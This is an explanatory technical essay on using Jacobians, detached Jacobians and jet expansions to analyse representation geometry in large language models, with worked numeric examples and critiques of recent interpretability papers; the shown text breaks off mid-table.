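# Jacobian-based analysis of representation geometry in large language models, and whether it reveals stable latent structure

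## What a Jacobian says about a language model, and what would count as stable structure

A Jacobian is the matrix of first derivatives of a function with several inputs and outputs. Each entry gives the rate at which one output changes as one input changes. A large language model is a long chain of such functions, which turn text into lists of numbers and those lists into predictions about the next word. Researchers compute Jacobians between points inside that chain to find which internal directions affect later ones, and which words become more likely as a result. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) averaged such matrices over many texts to build the Jacobian lens, which they used to argue that Anthropic's Claude models maintain a small privileged set of internal representations for reasoning and report. It is difficult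 to support such a claim about a whole model with derivatives, because a derivative describes a function only near one point.

### The parts of a model

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token's position in the sequence, the model holds a vector, typically a list of several thousand numbers. At first, this vector encodes little more than which token is there. A stack of layers then updates it. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier positions but never later ones, and a feed-forward block, which works on each position separately. Both blocks add their output to the existing vector rather than replacing it.

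The residual stream is the running vector at a position. Gurnee and colleagues describe it as a shared memory that every layer reads from and writes to. An activation is the stream's value at one layer and one position. After the last layer, the model rescales the activation and multiplies it by a fixed unembedding matrix to get one score for each token in the vocabulary, and these scores determine the prediction.

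A "direction" here is a vector with the same number of entries as an activation. Moving an activation along a direction means adding a multiple of that vector to it. Researchers call this steering when they do it deliberately and observe how the output changes.

### From a small change to a matrix

If we add a small change δ to an activation h and run the remaining layers as usual, an activation h′ at a later layer changes by approximately Jδ, where J is the Jacobian of h′ with respect to h. The activation h′ can be at the same position as h or a later one. The entry in row i and column j of J is the derivative of the i-th number in h′ with respect to the j-th number in h. Activations in the Llama and OLMo models in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) have 4,096 numbers each, so a Jacobian between two of them has about 16.8 million entries.

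A Jacobian can relate two activations that are one layer apart or at opposite ends of the model. A single layer adds an update to its input, so its Jacobian is the identity matrix plus the derivative of that update with respect to the input.

The Jacobian of a nonlinear function can change from one input to another. Let f(x, y) = (x + y², y). Like a layer, this function passes its input on and adds something to it, here y² to the first number. The rows of its Jacobian are (1, 2y) and (0, 1). At (0, 0) this is the identity matrix, so a small change in y has no first-order effect on the first output. At (0, 1) the top row is (1, 2), so the first output changes twice as fast as y does.

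Starting from (0, 1), if y rises by 0.1, the first output goes from 1 to 1.21, a change of 0.21 where the Jacobian predicts 0.20. If y rises by 1, the first output goes from 1 to 4, a change of 3 where the Jacobian predicts 2. The error is exactly the square of the step, so it is negligible for small steps but grows quickly. The Jacobian fails in a worse way at (0, 0), where it predicts that a step in y won't change the first output at all, but a step of 1 changes it by 1.

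Something similar happens in real models. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024), an early study of this question, reports initial results from blending the activations of two prompts after the first layer.

The researchers moved gradually from one prompt's activation to the other's and measured the change in the output. The output barely changed for long stretches, then changed quickly at a boundary. A path between two prompts typically crossed only one boundary, and the boundaries grew sharper with training and model size. A Jacobian computed well inside one of these stretches would contain little information about the boundary, much as the matrix at (0, 0) contains no information about y².

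Sensitivity can also build up as the model generates text. Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, made small random changes to a prompt's initial vectors and followed the activations through the generated text. Paths that began close together stayed bounded but separated in intermittent jumps, which a first-order description approximates poorly.

### Singular vectors

A Jacobian J with millions of entries is too large to read entry by entry, so researchers usually apply the singular value decomposition, which rewrites any matrix as a set of paired directions. Each pair has an input direction v, an output direction u and a nonnegative number s, the singular value, such that Jv = su. J therefore turns a unit step along v into a step of length s along u. The top input direction produces the largest response, and each later one produces the largest response among directions perpendicular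 to all the earlier ones. The forum post *an exploration of the j lens* compares these directions to knobs ordered by strength.

For the small function at (0, 1), the top singular value is about 2.41 and the other is about 0.41. The top value's input direction is roughly (0.38, 0.92) and its output direction is roughly (0.92, 0.38), so a small change mostly in y produces a change mostly in the first output coordinate. At (0, 0), both singular values are 1 and the Jacobian leaves every direction unchanged, so the decomposition doesn't single out any direction.

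Which direction produces the "largest response" depends on how size is measured. Suppose someone records the input y in units a tenth as large and leaves the outputs alone. The Jacobian at (0, 0), which was the identity matrix, then has singular values of 1 and 0.1, although the function is the same. *an exploration of the j lens* reports a version of this problem in Gemma-4-31B, whose final rescaling shrinks some coordinates about 30 times more than others. A few directions seemed to account for nearly all the influence when measured before that rescaling, but they had little effect on the vocabulary scores, and steering along them did little. The paper describes its analysis as unfinished, but the dependence on units applies to Jacobians in general.

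### Why researchers hope for more than a local description

The hope of finding stable structure comes from the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that neural networks represent concepts as directions. In its best-known illustration, which predates today's models, the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" is close to "man" minus "woman" in some word embeddings. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) also cites a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet. When researchers increased its activation, the model started writing about the bridge.

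Jacobians at different inputs should give the same result for a concept if the concept is the same direction in every text and the later layers always respond to that direction in the same way. Both conditions are needed. In the small function, a step in x changes the output by (1, 0) per unit wherever it starts. A step in y changes it by (0, 1) per unit at the origin but by (2, 1) per unit at the point (0, 1). A nonlinear function can therefore contain directions with a constant effect, and those are the ones worth looking for in a language model.

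A single prompt's Jacobian is not enough to find stable structure because, as Gurnee and colleagues point out, it mixes the model's general disposition to put a concept into words with the particular use of the concept in that prompt. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, separate the two in an illustrative model, where each Jacobian is a sum of shared input-output pairs and pairs specific to the context. They also define context coherence, which measures how much responses agree across contexts. For a given input direction, it is the length of the average response divided by the average length of the response. It equals 1 if every context gives the same response and 0 if the responses cancel. They suggest that an instruction such as "today is opposite day" could change how a model processes a feature. They do not assume that real models contain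 exactly shared directions, and their more general argument does not require them.

The evidence for concepts as directions is mixed. Lee and colleagues list counterexamples in which models represent days of the week and months as circles, and numbers in addition problems as spirals. The choice of concept also matters. In a model trained on the board game Othello, linear classifiers told black stones from white with only 62–75% accuracy, while classifiers for "my stone" against "your stone" reached 99%. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong claim that all features are universal and cleanly separated directions "almost certainly false" for transformer language models, but still finds linear directions a useful approximation for some features.

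Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim about linear representation has a definite meaning only when it specifies the model, layer, feature and dataset. They also distinguish two claims that papers often conflate: that a feature is linearly readable from an activation, and that later computation uses it. A Jacobian is relevant to the second claim because it predicts how later computation would change if an activation moved along a direction, whether or not ordinary text ever moves it that way.

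### Five tests of stability

"Stable latent structure" can mean at least five things, each with its own test.

1. **Inputs.** Compute Jacobians at many different texts and compare what they do to the same direction. Context coherence is one way of scoring the result.
2. **Estimation samples.** Repeat the whole calculation on a fresh set of texts and see whether the same directions come out. Gurnee and colleagues averaged over one thousand prompts, so a second thousand would be the natural check.
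3. **Interventions of realistic size.** Push the activation by an amount comparable to what the model's own layers add, and check both the size and the direction of the response.
4. **Layers and training.** Look for the structure at other depths, and in saved copies of the model from earlier and later in training.
5. **Independently trained models.** Look for it in models with different starting weights, data or architecture.

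Passing one of these tests does not imply passing another. Agreement between samples is perhaps the easiest to overinterpret, because an averaged Jacobian can be repeatable even when the individual matrices behind it disagree. Similarly, two surveys can agree on the average height of a population to within a few millimetres even though the people in it differ by half a metre.

Jacobians that agree across inputs can still give wrong predictions for large steps. In the small function, the Jacobian is the identity at every point with y = 0. Someone who sampled only those points would find perfect agreement across inputs and across samples, but their prediction of the first output after a step of 1 in y would be off by 1.

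But a model's response can sometimes stay close to linear even over large steps. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) scaled one layer's contribution to the residual stream from zero to twice its normal size. The next layer tended to oppose that contribution, and its opposition changed almost linearly with the scaling. This is encouraging for local methods, but it covers only neighbouring layers and one measure, the cosine of the angle between two contributions. A response can look close to linear on that measure and still depart from the Jacobian's prediction in other directions.

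In the same work, Patrawala and colleagues found a pattern that passes some tests and fails others. Over about 100,000 tokens, the contributions of adjacent layers pointed partly against each other, with an average cosine of about −0.2. This held across types of text, model sizes and chat-tuned versions. It appeared in five of the seven model families examined but not in GPT-2 or Microsoft's Phi models. In OLMo 7B, it was absent 5% of the way through training, began to appear by 21%, and strengthened after that. Someone who had studied only finished Llama models would have had no reason to expect either exception, however much text they used.

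Comparing layers or models also requires a definition of "the same". Two activations may each contain 4,096 numbers, but the tenth number may not play the same role in both. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that researchers must specify in advance which changes of coordinates merely redescribe the same representation. If only rotations, reflections and shifts count, then the distances between activations and the angles they form are real properties of the representation. If any invertible linear change counts, those distances and angles are not real properties, but weaker ones remain, such as which points lie on a common line or how many dimensions a subspace has.

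The strength of a cross-model result depends on which maps between the models the comparison allows. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) claims that language and vision models agree approximately up to a rotation. This is a stronger claim than agreement up to an arbitrary linear map, since a rotation cannot stretch one model's directions to fit another's. But a rotation in 4,096 dimensions still has about 8.4 million adjustable quantities, so anyone who fits one to a set of words needs to test it on words left out of the fit.

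## Computing the linear map at a single input

Every test of stability starts with one of two kinds of matrix, computed at a single input. The ordinary Jacobian contains the model's derivatives, so it predicts how the output responds to a small change in the input. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (Golden, 2025) introduced the detached Jacobian, which reproduces the output when multiplied by the input. In general, no single matrix can both predict the response to small changes and reproduce the output.

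### Two slopes for one function

The Swish function, x·sigmoid(x), which many language models use in their feed-forward blocks, illustrates the difference with just one input and one output. Its sigmoid factor lies between 0 and 1 and acts as a gate that lets through nearly all of a large positive x and almost none of a large negative x.

At x = 2, the gate is 0.881 and the output is 1.762. The ordinary slope is 1.091, the sum of 0.881 from the change in x and 0.210 from the change in the gate. The detached slope is 0.881, because the gate is fixed at that value and the function is treated as 0.881 times x.

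| At x = 2 | Ordinary slope (1.091) | Detached slope (0.881) | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output, as slope × 2 | 2.18 | 1.762 | 1.762 |
| Rise in output when x goes to 2.1, as slope × 0.1 | 0.109 | 0.088 | 0.109 |

On a graph, the ordinary slope is that of the tangent at x = 2, and the detached slope is that of the straight line from the origin to the same point on the curve. The tangent, y = 1.091x − 0.42, needs its intercept to pass through this point. When Golden multiplied ordinary Jacobians by a model's input, the result was far from the output. We should expect this because the multiplication leaves out the intercept, and it isn't evidence that the ordinary Jacobian describes small changes poorly.

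The Jacobian lens averages ordinary Jacobians. *A review of Anthropic's Global Workspace paper*, which Anthropic requested, says they are appealing because they describe what a model becomes more likely to output when a concept's activation rises by an infinitesimal amount. The review's claim that this amount is too small to change the nonlinear parts is not quite right. In the Swish example, the gate's movement contributes 0.210 of the ordinary slope of 1.091, and only the detached slope leaves that out.

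### Freezing gates, normalisation and attention

Golden's method relies on writing each operation in the model as A(x)·x, where A(x) is a matrix that depends on the input. The analyst runs the model on an input x\*, holds every A at its value from that run, and differentiates with respect to the remaining x alone. Software for training neural networks has a command that keeps a quantity's value but treats it as a constant in the derivative. Holding the matrices fixed this way doesn't change the model's output or weights. The method requires linear layers without added constants, because a constant cannot be written as a matrix times x.

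Gates work as in the Swish example. Normalisation divides an activation by its overall size, so Golden freezes the divisor. The activation (3, 4) has a root-mean-square size of 3.54, so normalising it gives about (0.85, 1.13). With the divisor fixed, the operation is multiplication by 0.283, which reproduces this result. The ordinary Jacobian multiplied by (3, 4) gives (0, 0), since making an activation longer doesn't change its normalised version. It therefore can't be used to rebuild the output, but it correctly predicts that the output won't change if the activation grows by 10%, whereas the detached Jacobian wrongly predicts that the output will grow by 10% too.

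An attention block computes a weighted sum of vectors from the current and earlier positions. Each vector is a fixed matrix times the activation at its position, so the sum is linear in the activations when the attention weights are held constant. But changing one word can also change how much attention other words receive. The ordinary Jacobian includes this effect to first order, while the detached Jacobian omits it.

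After all the freezing, the final activation y\* is a sum with one term for each input token:

y\* = J₀⁺(x\*)·x₀\* + J₁⁺(x\*)·x₁\* + … + Jₖ⁺(x\*)·xₖ\*

Here xᵢ\* is the initial vector of token i and Jᵢ⁺ is its detached Jacobian. Each matrix depends on the whole prompt but multiplies only its own token's vector. The sum therefore divides the entire output among the tokens, which makes it attractive for tracing where a prediction came from.

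However, there can be more than one way to divide it. Consider the product of two numbers, a·b, at a = 2 and b = 3. If we freeze a, the map is "0 times a plus 2 times b", which gives 6. If we freeze b, it is "3 times a plus 0 times b", which also gives 6. Both are exact, but one credits the whole output to b and the other credits it to a. (The ordinary derivative is 3 for a and 2 for b, which gives 12.)

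Real models contain products like this. Llama 3's feed-forward blocks multiply Swish(Wx) by Zx, where W and Z are fixed matrices. *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025), an earlier version of the work, froze the whole Swish factor and let Zx vary. Freezing Zx and the sigmoid inside Swish instead would reproduce the output equally well with a different matrix. An exact reconstruction therefore doesn't establish that a particular detached Jacobian is the right account of how the model reached its output.

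### Exactness and dimension in real models

Golden tested the method on Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models with up to 14 billion parameters, and also demonstrated it on Phi 4, Ministral, OLMo 2 and a distilled DeepSeek model. In double-precision arithmetic, the relative error of the reconstruction was below 10⁻¹³. Golden's earlier version reported errors of about 10⁻⁶ in single precision and 10⁻³ in half precision, and included a compressed Llama model with 70 billion parameters. Because the error shrinks as the arithmetic gets more precise, it almost certainly comes from rounding and not from some part of the computation that the method misses.

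Golden measured how many directions a matrix uses by computing its stable rank, the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. The stable rank is n if the matrix stretches n directions equally and maps the rest to zero, and it is close to 1 if one direction dominates. Across 100 short phrases, the average stable rank for the first token was 1.01 in Qwen 3 4B and 1.06 in Llama 3.2 3B. The two averages are not quite comparable, because Llama's first token is a marker for the start of the text and Qwen's is the first piece of the phrase. For later tokens, Qwen had the higher stable ranks.

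Stable rank is based on squared singular values, so it can be near 1 even when other directions matter. A matrix with a stable rank of 1.06 could have a second singular value almost a quarter as large as the first. Stable rank also depends on the choice of units, as all singular values do.

Golden then followed one prompt, "The bridge out of Marin is the", through the 28 layers of Llama 3.2 3B. The stable rank of the map from the input to each layer fell steadily with depth. The stable rank of the individual layers' maps instead had a large peak near the end.

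Some of the fall in stable rank with depth may come from multiplying many matrices together. A layer that doubles one direction and leaves the only other direction unchanged has a stable rank of 1.25. Ten such layers in a row stretch the first direction by a factor of 1,024 and still leave the other unchanged, so the stable rank of the whole map falls to about 1.000001.

### Reading the singular vectors as words

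Golden decoded the output directions with the unembedding matrix and matched the input directions to the most similar token vectors. For the same prompt, Llama 3.2 3B predicted "most". Its leading output directions decoded to words such as "most" and "first". The input directions matched "bridge", "Marin" and "is", along with tokens that had no clear connection to the prompt.

In Qwen 3 14B, the early layers produced unintelligible tokens. By layer 25 the decoded words included "bridge", "highway" and "exit", and the model's prediction, "only", became prominent in later layers. But the third-ranked directions at layers 28 and 29 also included "Saddam", "Mosul" and "Elvis".

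Golden also sorted the results for the 100 short phrases into categories. For 21 phrases, the leading directions in both Llama and Qwen corresponded to similar common continuations, such as "the" and "a" after "To see". For 38, Qwen's secondary directions included related words in other languages. After "The fast car", for example, they included Chinese words for speed, motion and chasing.

It is not very surprising that a leading output direction decodes to a likely next word. The detached Jacobians have to add up to the model's output, and Golden found that the first token's matrix had the largest singular values. If that matrix supplies most of the output and has a stable rank near 1, its leading output direction must be close to the output, which decodes to the prediction by definition. The secondary directions don't have to be close to the output, so the Chinese words for speed are more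 informative than the "the" and "a" after "To see".

### Why a low rank at each input doesn't make the model low-dimensional

Golden concludes that language models "operate in extremely low-dimensional subspaces". In a comment on the review of Gurnee and colleagues' paper, Golden adds that the dimension of a representation can be computed exactly because the linear map has no higher-order terms.

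Because every input gets its own matrix, the matrices can be exact and have the lowest possible rank at every input even when the function they describe is not low-dimensional. Consider a function that returns its input unchanged, in 4,096 dimensions. At any nonzero input x, the matrix xxᵀ/|x|² maps x to itself, so it reproduces the output exactly. Its stable rank is 1, because everything it produces lies along x. But as x varies, the function's outputs span all 4,096 dimensions.

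For this function, Golden's procedure would instead give the identity matrix, whose stable rank is 4,096. The low stable ranks in language models therefore reflect a real property of the frozen maps, but they measure the dimension of the map at one prompt, not of the model's representations in general.

The decoded words suggest that the leading direction changes from prompt to prompt. It decodes to "better" after "Should have known" and to articles after "To see", and it would be hard for a model to predict different words if the direction stayed the same. Supporting a claim about a shared subspace would require collecting the leading directions from many varied prompts and measuring how many dimensions they span. Golden proposes computing detached Jacobians for many predictions in a dataset, but leaves this to future work.

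The matrices also change between nearby inputs. In a network built from ReLU functions (which pass positive numbers through and turn negative ones into zero) and without added constants, one matrix is exact throughout a region of inputs. Golden calls transformers only "pointwise" linear and expects a detached Jacobian to be very different even a short distance away. Golden argues that this matters less for language models, since real prompts consist of tokens and nobody needs the points between them. That is reasonable for the initial vectors but less convincing for activations in the middle of the model, which steering moves to points that may not correspond to any prompt.

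Golden computed the detached Jacobian for the phrase "The Golden Gate" up to an intermediate layer, applied it to the initial vectors of an unrelated prompt, "Here is a painting of the", and blended the result into that prompt's activations. Qwen 3 8B then completed the prompt with the Golden Gate Bridge. Golden takes this as validation that the Jacobian captures semantic content.

The experiment was a pilot with one example for each of three models. A matrix with a stable rank near 1 sends almost any input towards the same output direction, so a matrix computed from "The Golden Gate" should push the output towards the bridge whichever prompt it multiplies. The result is therefore stronger evidence that a matrix retains information about its original prompt than that matrices from different prompts are similar.

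### Jet expansions and their remainder

If a first-order description is too crude, an analyst can add higher derivatives. For example, we can use the derivatives of Swish at x = 2 to predict its output at x = 0, where the true value is 0. The tangent gives −0.42, adding the second derivative gives −0.32, and adding the third gives −0.10. A jet of order k is a Taylor polynomial of this kind, with derivatives up to the k-th, treated as a function.

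Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) use jets differently in *Decomposing LLM Computation with Jets*, to separate the routes that information takes through a model. In a model with two blocks, the second block receives the sum of the initial vector and the first block's output. If the blocks were linear, the second block would act on each part separately and add the results, so the model would split into four routes: one that skips both blocks, one through each block alone, and one through both. With L blocks there would be 2ᴸ routes, or about 4.3 billion for 32 blocks.

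Nonlinear blocks don't split in this way, so Chen and colleagues approximate the split by expanding a block around each part of its input separately and taking a weighted average of the results, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. They define the remainder as the model's output minus the sum of the routes. The routes plus the remainder therefore always equal the output, even if the analyst chose the expansion poorly, and only the size of the remainder measures how good the split is.

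A ReLU function shows how the remainder arises. Suppose its input is 2, the sum of two parts, 3 and −1, so the output is 2. A first-order expansion around 3 predicts 2, and an expansion around −1 predicts 0. With equal weights, the average is 1 and the remainder is 1. Putting all the weight on the first expansion makes the remainder zero. But if the parts are 3 and −5, the input is −2 and the output is 0. The expansions now predict −2 and 0, so all the weight has to go on the second to make the remainder zero. An exact split is possible in both cases, but only with weights that change with the input. This is much the same limitation as needing a new detached Jacobian for each prompt.

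Adding more derivatives does not generally eliminate the remainder. A Taylor polynomial is accurate near its centre, and here the analyst centres it on parts of the activation that may be far from the whole activation. An earlier preprint, *Jet Expansions of Residual Computation* (2024), points out that this holds even for functions whose Taylor series converge everywhere. Chen and colleagues therefore present the method as a way to rewrite a computation so that people can interpret it, not to minimise approximation error.

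The remainder can be fairly small. For one sentence in GPT-Neo 2.7B, with weights fitted to reduce the remainder, the vocabulary scores from first-order routes had a cosine similarity of 0.993 with the model's own scores, and the top token matched at every position. Even so, the component of the expansion perpendicular to the model's scores was about 12% of the expansion's length.

The framework also clarifies the logit lens, an older technique that applies the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix to an activation from an earlier layer. Chen and colleagues show that this is a zeroth-order jet, which evaluates the final readout at the earlier activation and ignores everything the later layers add. The first-order version includes the readout's linear response to those additions. They found this version more meaningful in GPT-Neo 2.7B, a model on which the logit lens is known to do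 badly.

Chen and colleagues don't need to sample inputs for the shortest routes. A route that starts from a single token has only as many possible inputs as the vocabulary has tokens, so they evaluate it on all of them and record which next tokens it favours. They did this for Llama 2 7B before and after chat training. The model's score on ToxiGen, a toxicity benchmark, fell from 21.25 to 0, but the weight on toxic word pairs fell only from 0.0345 to 0.0338. On the hardest prompts from another benchmark, the toxicity score was 84% for the chat model and 88% for the original.

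They conclude that the training masked toxic associations without erasing them. The hard prompts support this, but the word-pair measure might miss what the training changed, since it covers only selected short routes.

### The cost of a full matrix and of a few products

An analyst typically computes a full Jacobian by running one backward pass for each number in the output activation, and each pass gives one row. Activations in Llama 3.2 3B have 3,072 numbers, so this takes 3,072 passes, often grouped into batches. For an eight-token prompt, this produces eight matrices of about 9.4 million entries each. Golden reports that computing them takes roughly 10 seconds on a graphics processor with 24 GB of memory.

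Golden also reports 20 seconds for Qwen 3 14B in double precision on a 40 GB processor. The weights alone would need about 112 GB at that precision, so the memory figure is probably wrong or doesn't account for offloading.

Many questions require only the product of the Jacobian J with a chosen vector v. The product Jv shows how a small step along v changes a later activation. An analyst can compute it in a single forward-mode pass, which carries the derivative along with the ordinary computation. A single backward pass from one word's score finds the direction that most raises that score. Either pass takes a small multiple of the compute needed to run the model once.

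An analyst can also easily check a Jacobian-vector product by running the model with and without a small step along v and dividing the difference in output by the step size. For Swish at x = 2, a step of 0.1 gives 1.093, close to the ordinary slope of 1.091 and far from the detached slope of 0.881.

Repeated products can also find the leading singular vectors. Repeatedly multiplying a random vector by J and then by the transpose of J turns it towards the top input direction. The related Lanczos method is more efficient and can find several directions at once. Golden used it to compute the top 16 singular vectors of detached Jacobians in Gemma 3 4B for prompts of up to 100 tokens. For prompts of more than 400 tokens, an 80 GB processor could compute only the top vector for each token. These leading vectors are enough to compare the strongest directions between layers, but not to reconstruct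 the output to thirteen decimal places.

Jets take more compute because they need higher derivatives and several expansion points. Chen and colleagues put the compute at N(F + kB) up to a constant factor, where N is the number of expansion points, k is the order, and F and B are the compute for a forward and a backward pass. With a few points at low order, this is small enough that they ran their lens experiments on a laptop. Expanding all 4.3 billion routes of a 32-block model is infeasible, so the analyst has to choose in advance which routes to examine.

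## Tracing how directions connect from layer to layer

By the chain rule, the Jacobian across two layers is the product J₂J₁, where J₁ is the Jacobian of the first layer and J₂ is the Jacobian of the second, evaluated at the activation it receives from the first. If J₁ turns a unit step along v into a step of length s along u, the two layers together turn it into s·J₂u. The result depends on how u lines up with the input directions of J₂, so the leading singular vectors of one layer don't show what later layers do with its output.

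Suppose J₁ stretches v by a factor of 10 and sends it in direction u, while J₂ stretches one input direction by 10 and shrinks a perpendicular one by 10. Together, the two layers stretch v by 100 if u matches the direction J₂ stretches, but leave its length unchanged if u matches the direction J₂ shrinks. Alignment between layers is unlikely to be accidental, because two random directions in 4,096 dimensions are almost perpendicular, with a cosine of about 1/64.

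The residual stream complicates this, because each layer's Jacobian includes the identity matrix I. If R is the rest of it, the product for two layers is

(I + R₂)(I + R₁) = I + R₁ + R₂ + R₂R₁

Only the last term requires the second layer's update to depend on the first's. The term R₁ carries the first layer's output past the second layer unchanged, so a direction that does not affect one layer's update can still affect a later layer.

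### Why eigenvalues can mislead

An eigenvector is a direction that a matrix stretches or shrinks without turning it, and the eigenvalue is the factor by which its length changes. A layer can enlarge some changes to its input even if all the eigenvalues of its Jacobian are below 1.

The matrix with rows (0.9, 5) and (0, 0.9) has both eigenvalues equal to 0.9, but it sends the unit vector (0, 1) to (5, 0.9), which has length 5.08. This stretch is visible in the singular values, 5.16 and 0.16, but not in the eigenvalues.

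This can matter over the whole depth of a model. If we apply the matrix to (0, 1) repeatedly, the vector's length peaks at about 19.4 after nine or ten steps. After 32 steps, the number of layers in Llama 3.1 8B, the length is still 6.1, whereas the eigenvalues alone would give 0.9³², or 0.034. The length eventually decays toward zero, as the eigenvalues imply, but this takes more steps than many models have layers.

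A matrix is normal if it has a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors, possibly with complex entries. Its singular values are then the absolute values of its eigenvalues, and this kind of temporary growth can't happen. Symmetric matrices and rotations are normal. The matrix above is non-normal. Its top input direction is (0.17, 0.99) and its top output direction is (0.99, 0.17), so the input it amplifies most comes out pointing in a very different direction.

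### Transformer block coupling

Aubry, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Block Coupling and Its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs*, compared singular vectors across layers in more than 30 language models, now several generations old. At points along the path of each token's activation through the layers, they computed R, the Jacobian minus the identity, both from a token to itself and from earlier tokens to later ones.

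To compare layers a and b, they used layer b's top K input and output directions as coordinates for layer a's Jacobian. If the layers share their top directions in the same order, the resulting K × K matrix A has layer a's top singular values on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The coupling score is

1 − ‖A − S‖ / (s₁ + … + sₖ)

where S is that ideal diagonal matrix, s₁ to sₖ are the K singular values, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries.

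Perfectly matched layers score 1, but unrelated layers can also score well above 0. If the directions are unrelated, A is close to zero and the score depends only on the singular values. Ten equal singular values then give a score of 0.68, and 410 equal values give 0.95. If one value is much larger than the rest, the score is close to 0. The score therefore measures how evenly a layer spreads its influence as well as how well its directions match another layer's.

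The matrices themselves are clearer evidence of alignment. On a prompt about the capital of France, A was close to diagonal between different layers in trained models but not in untrained ones. Aubry and colleagues also found that the directions matched across the paths of different tokens, although the influence of one token on another was less consistent. In two Pythia models, coupling grew during training and became strongest between nearby layers.

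Two layers can share directions without the later one responding to what the earlier one adds. Suppose 32 layers have the same R, which turns a unit step along v into a step of 0.1 along u. Coupling is then perfect whatever the angle between u and v. If u is perpendicular to v, no layer responds to what the others add, and a unit step along v produces a total of 3.2 along u. If u equals v, each layer also amplifies what earlier layers added, and the step grows by a factor of 1.1³², or about 21. Aubry and colleagues assume that input and output directions match when they use coupling to explain why activations in most of the models grow roughly exponentially with depth.

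Average coupling also predicted benchmark performance, with an R² of 0.8 across models. It was a better predictor than parameter count, layer count or activation size. This suggests that coupling isn't limited to one model family.

The correlation can't show that coupling makes models better. Training increases both coupling and accuracy, so differences in the amount or quality of training could explain the relationship. The models also aren't independent, since they include several sizes of Llama 2 and several models derived from it. The reported p-value of about 10⁻⁹ is therefore too small.

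Aubry and colleagues also trained three small image classifiers that differed only in how often training randomly skipped layers, and found an R² of 0.93 between coupling and accuracy. But they measured each classifier at many points in training, and both quantities would tend to rise as training progressed anyway. A stronger test would be to train otherwise identical models with a penalty that raises or lowers coupling, then compare their accuracy.

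### How layer Jacobians change with depth

*Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* reports the full Jacobian, including the identity term, for every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B. The inputs were the last tokens of 1,000 WikiText passages. For OLMo, the researchers compared the initial random weights with checkpoints from one third of the way through pretraining and from the end.

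The analysis took each activation from the full text but computed the layer's Jacobian as if that token were the only one. With a single token, all the attention weight goes to that token, so the Jacobian omits any effect of a change in the activation on how much attention other tokens receive. The layer's output for the isolated token also generally differs from the activation that the next layer received in the full text. A product of these Jacobians therefore only approximates the derivative of the model's computation.

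About 98% of the averaged Jacobians' eigenvalues came in complex pairs, each of which represents a plane that the matrix rotates and stretches. We'd expect about the same percentage without any learned structure, because a matrix of the same size filled with independent Gaussian random numbers would have only about 51 real eigenvalues on average, which leaves almost 99% in complex pairs. The paper, however, interprets the 98% as evidence that trained models route information through rotations.

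Other measures did vary with depth. The condition number, which is the largest singular value divided by the smallest, was about a million in Llama's first five layers. It fell to between 100 and 1,000 in the next fifteen and rose to between 100,000 and a million in the last twelve.

To measure non-normality, the researchers computed the overlap between a layer's top 64 input directions and its top 64 output directions. This overlap, called self-alignment, is 1 if both sets span the same subspace and about 0.016 for random directions. In Llama, it rose from 0.04 at layer 2 to 0.70 at layer 29. A second measure, the Henrici departure, is 0 for a normal matrix and 0.97 for the two-by-two example above. It fell from 0.91 to 0.47.

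The early layers respond most strongly to some directions and write mainly to others. The paper calls them "near-pure rotators", which is less accurate because a pure rotation is a normal matrix, so its Henrici departure is 0.

The late layers appear more symmetric because the identity makes up more of their Jacobians. In Llama, the self-alignment of R, the Jacobian without the identity, never exceeded about 0.20, and the size of R relative to the full Jacobian fell from 0.96 to 0.52. These numbers support the identity as the explanation, although the paper argues that the low self-alignment of R rules it out. The numbers are also evidence against the assumption that a layer's input and output directions match, which Aubry and colleagues needed to explain exponential growth.

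The researchers then compared each layer's top 64 output directions with the next layer's top 64 input directions. The average overlap was 0.016 in Llama, no better than chance, and 0.032 in trained OLMo. With the identity removed, OLMo's average rose to 0.060, or 3.8 times chance, and reached 0.09–0.15 in layers 6 to 14. Llama had no such peak. Each layer therefore passes little to the next through their strongest directions, although the residual stream can carry a layer's output to any later layer.

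### The dimensional collapse and the removal of non-normality

To study the model from end to end, the researchers multiplied the layer Jacobians together and computed the effective rank of the product. Effective rank is the exponential of the entropy of the squared singular values, after each is divided by their sum. Like stable rank, it equals n if n singular values are equal and the rest are zero.

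Llama's effective rank was about 436 for the last layer alone but only 6.7 for all 32 layers, and Gemma's fell to 5.9 over 42 layers. The paper concludes that only about seven of Llama's 4,096 directions "survive end-to-end", but a low effective rank doesn't mean the other directions disappear. A matrix with one singular value of 10 and a hundred of 1 has an effective rank of 20, even though it doesn't shorten vectors along any of those 101 directions.

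In OLMo, the effective rank of the full product fell about eightfold, from about 326 before training to 42 after it. The paper describes a fall of two orders of magnitude, but it compares the trained product with a single untrained layer. The fall between the two products could be larger than eightfold, because the calculation kept only 512 directions of each product, which capped the effective rank at 512.

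Repeated multiplication can itself reduce effective rank, and the untrained model is a weak control for this because most of its layers are close to the identity. A better control comes from an experiment in which the researchers used the Schur decomposition to separate each averaged Jacobian into its eigenvalues and a non-normal part. This decomposition finds perpendicular coordinates, generally complex, in which the matrix has its eigenvalues on the diagonal, zeros below the diagonal, and the non-normal part above it. In the two-by-two example, the non-normal part is the 5, and removing it leaves a matrix that shrinks every vector by 10%.

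| Effective rank of the full product | Non-normal part removed | Unchanged | Doubled | Replaced with random numbers of the same total size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45.4 | 7.1 | 2.5 | 215.9 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 314 | 55.5 | 12.4 | 349.4 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 39.3 | 5.9 | 1.6 | – |

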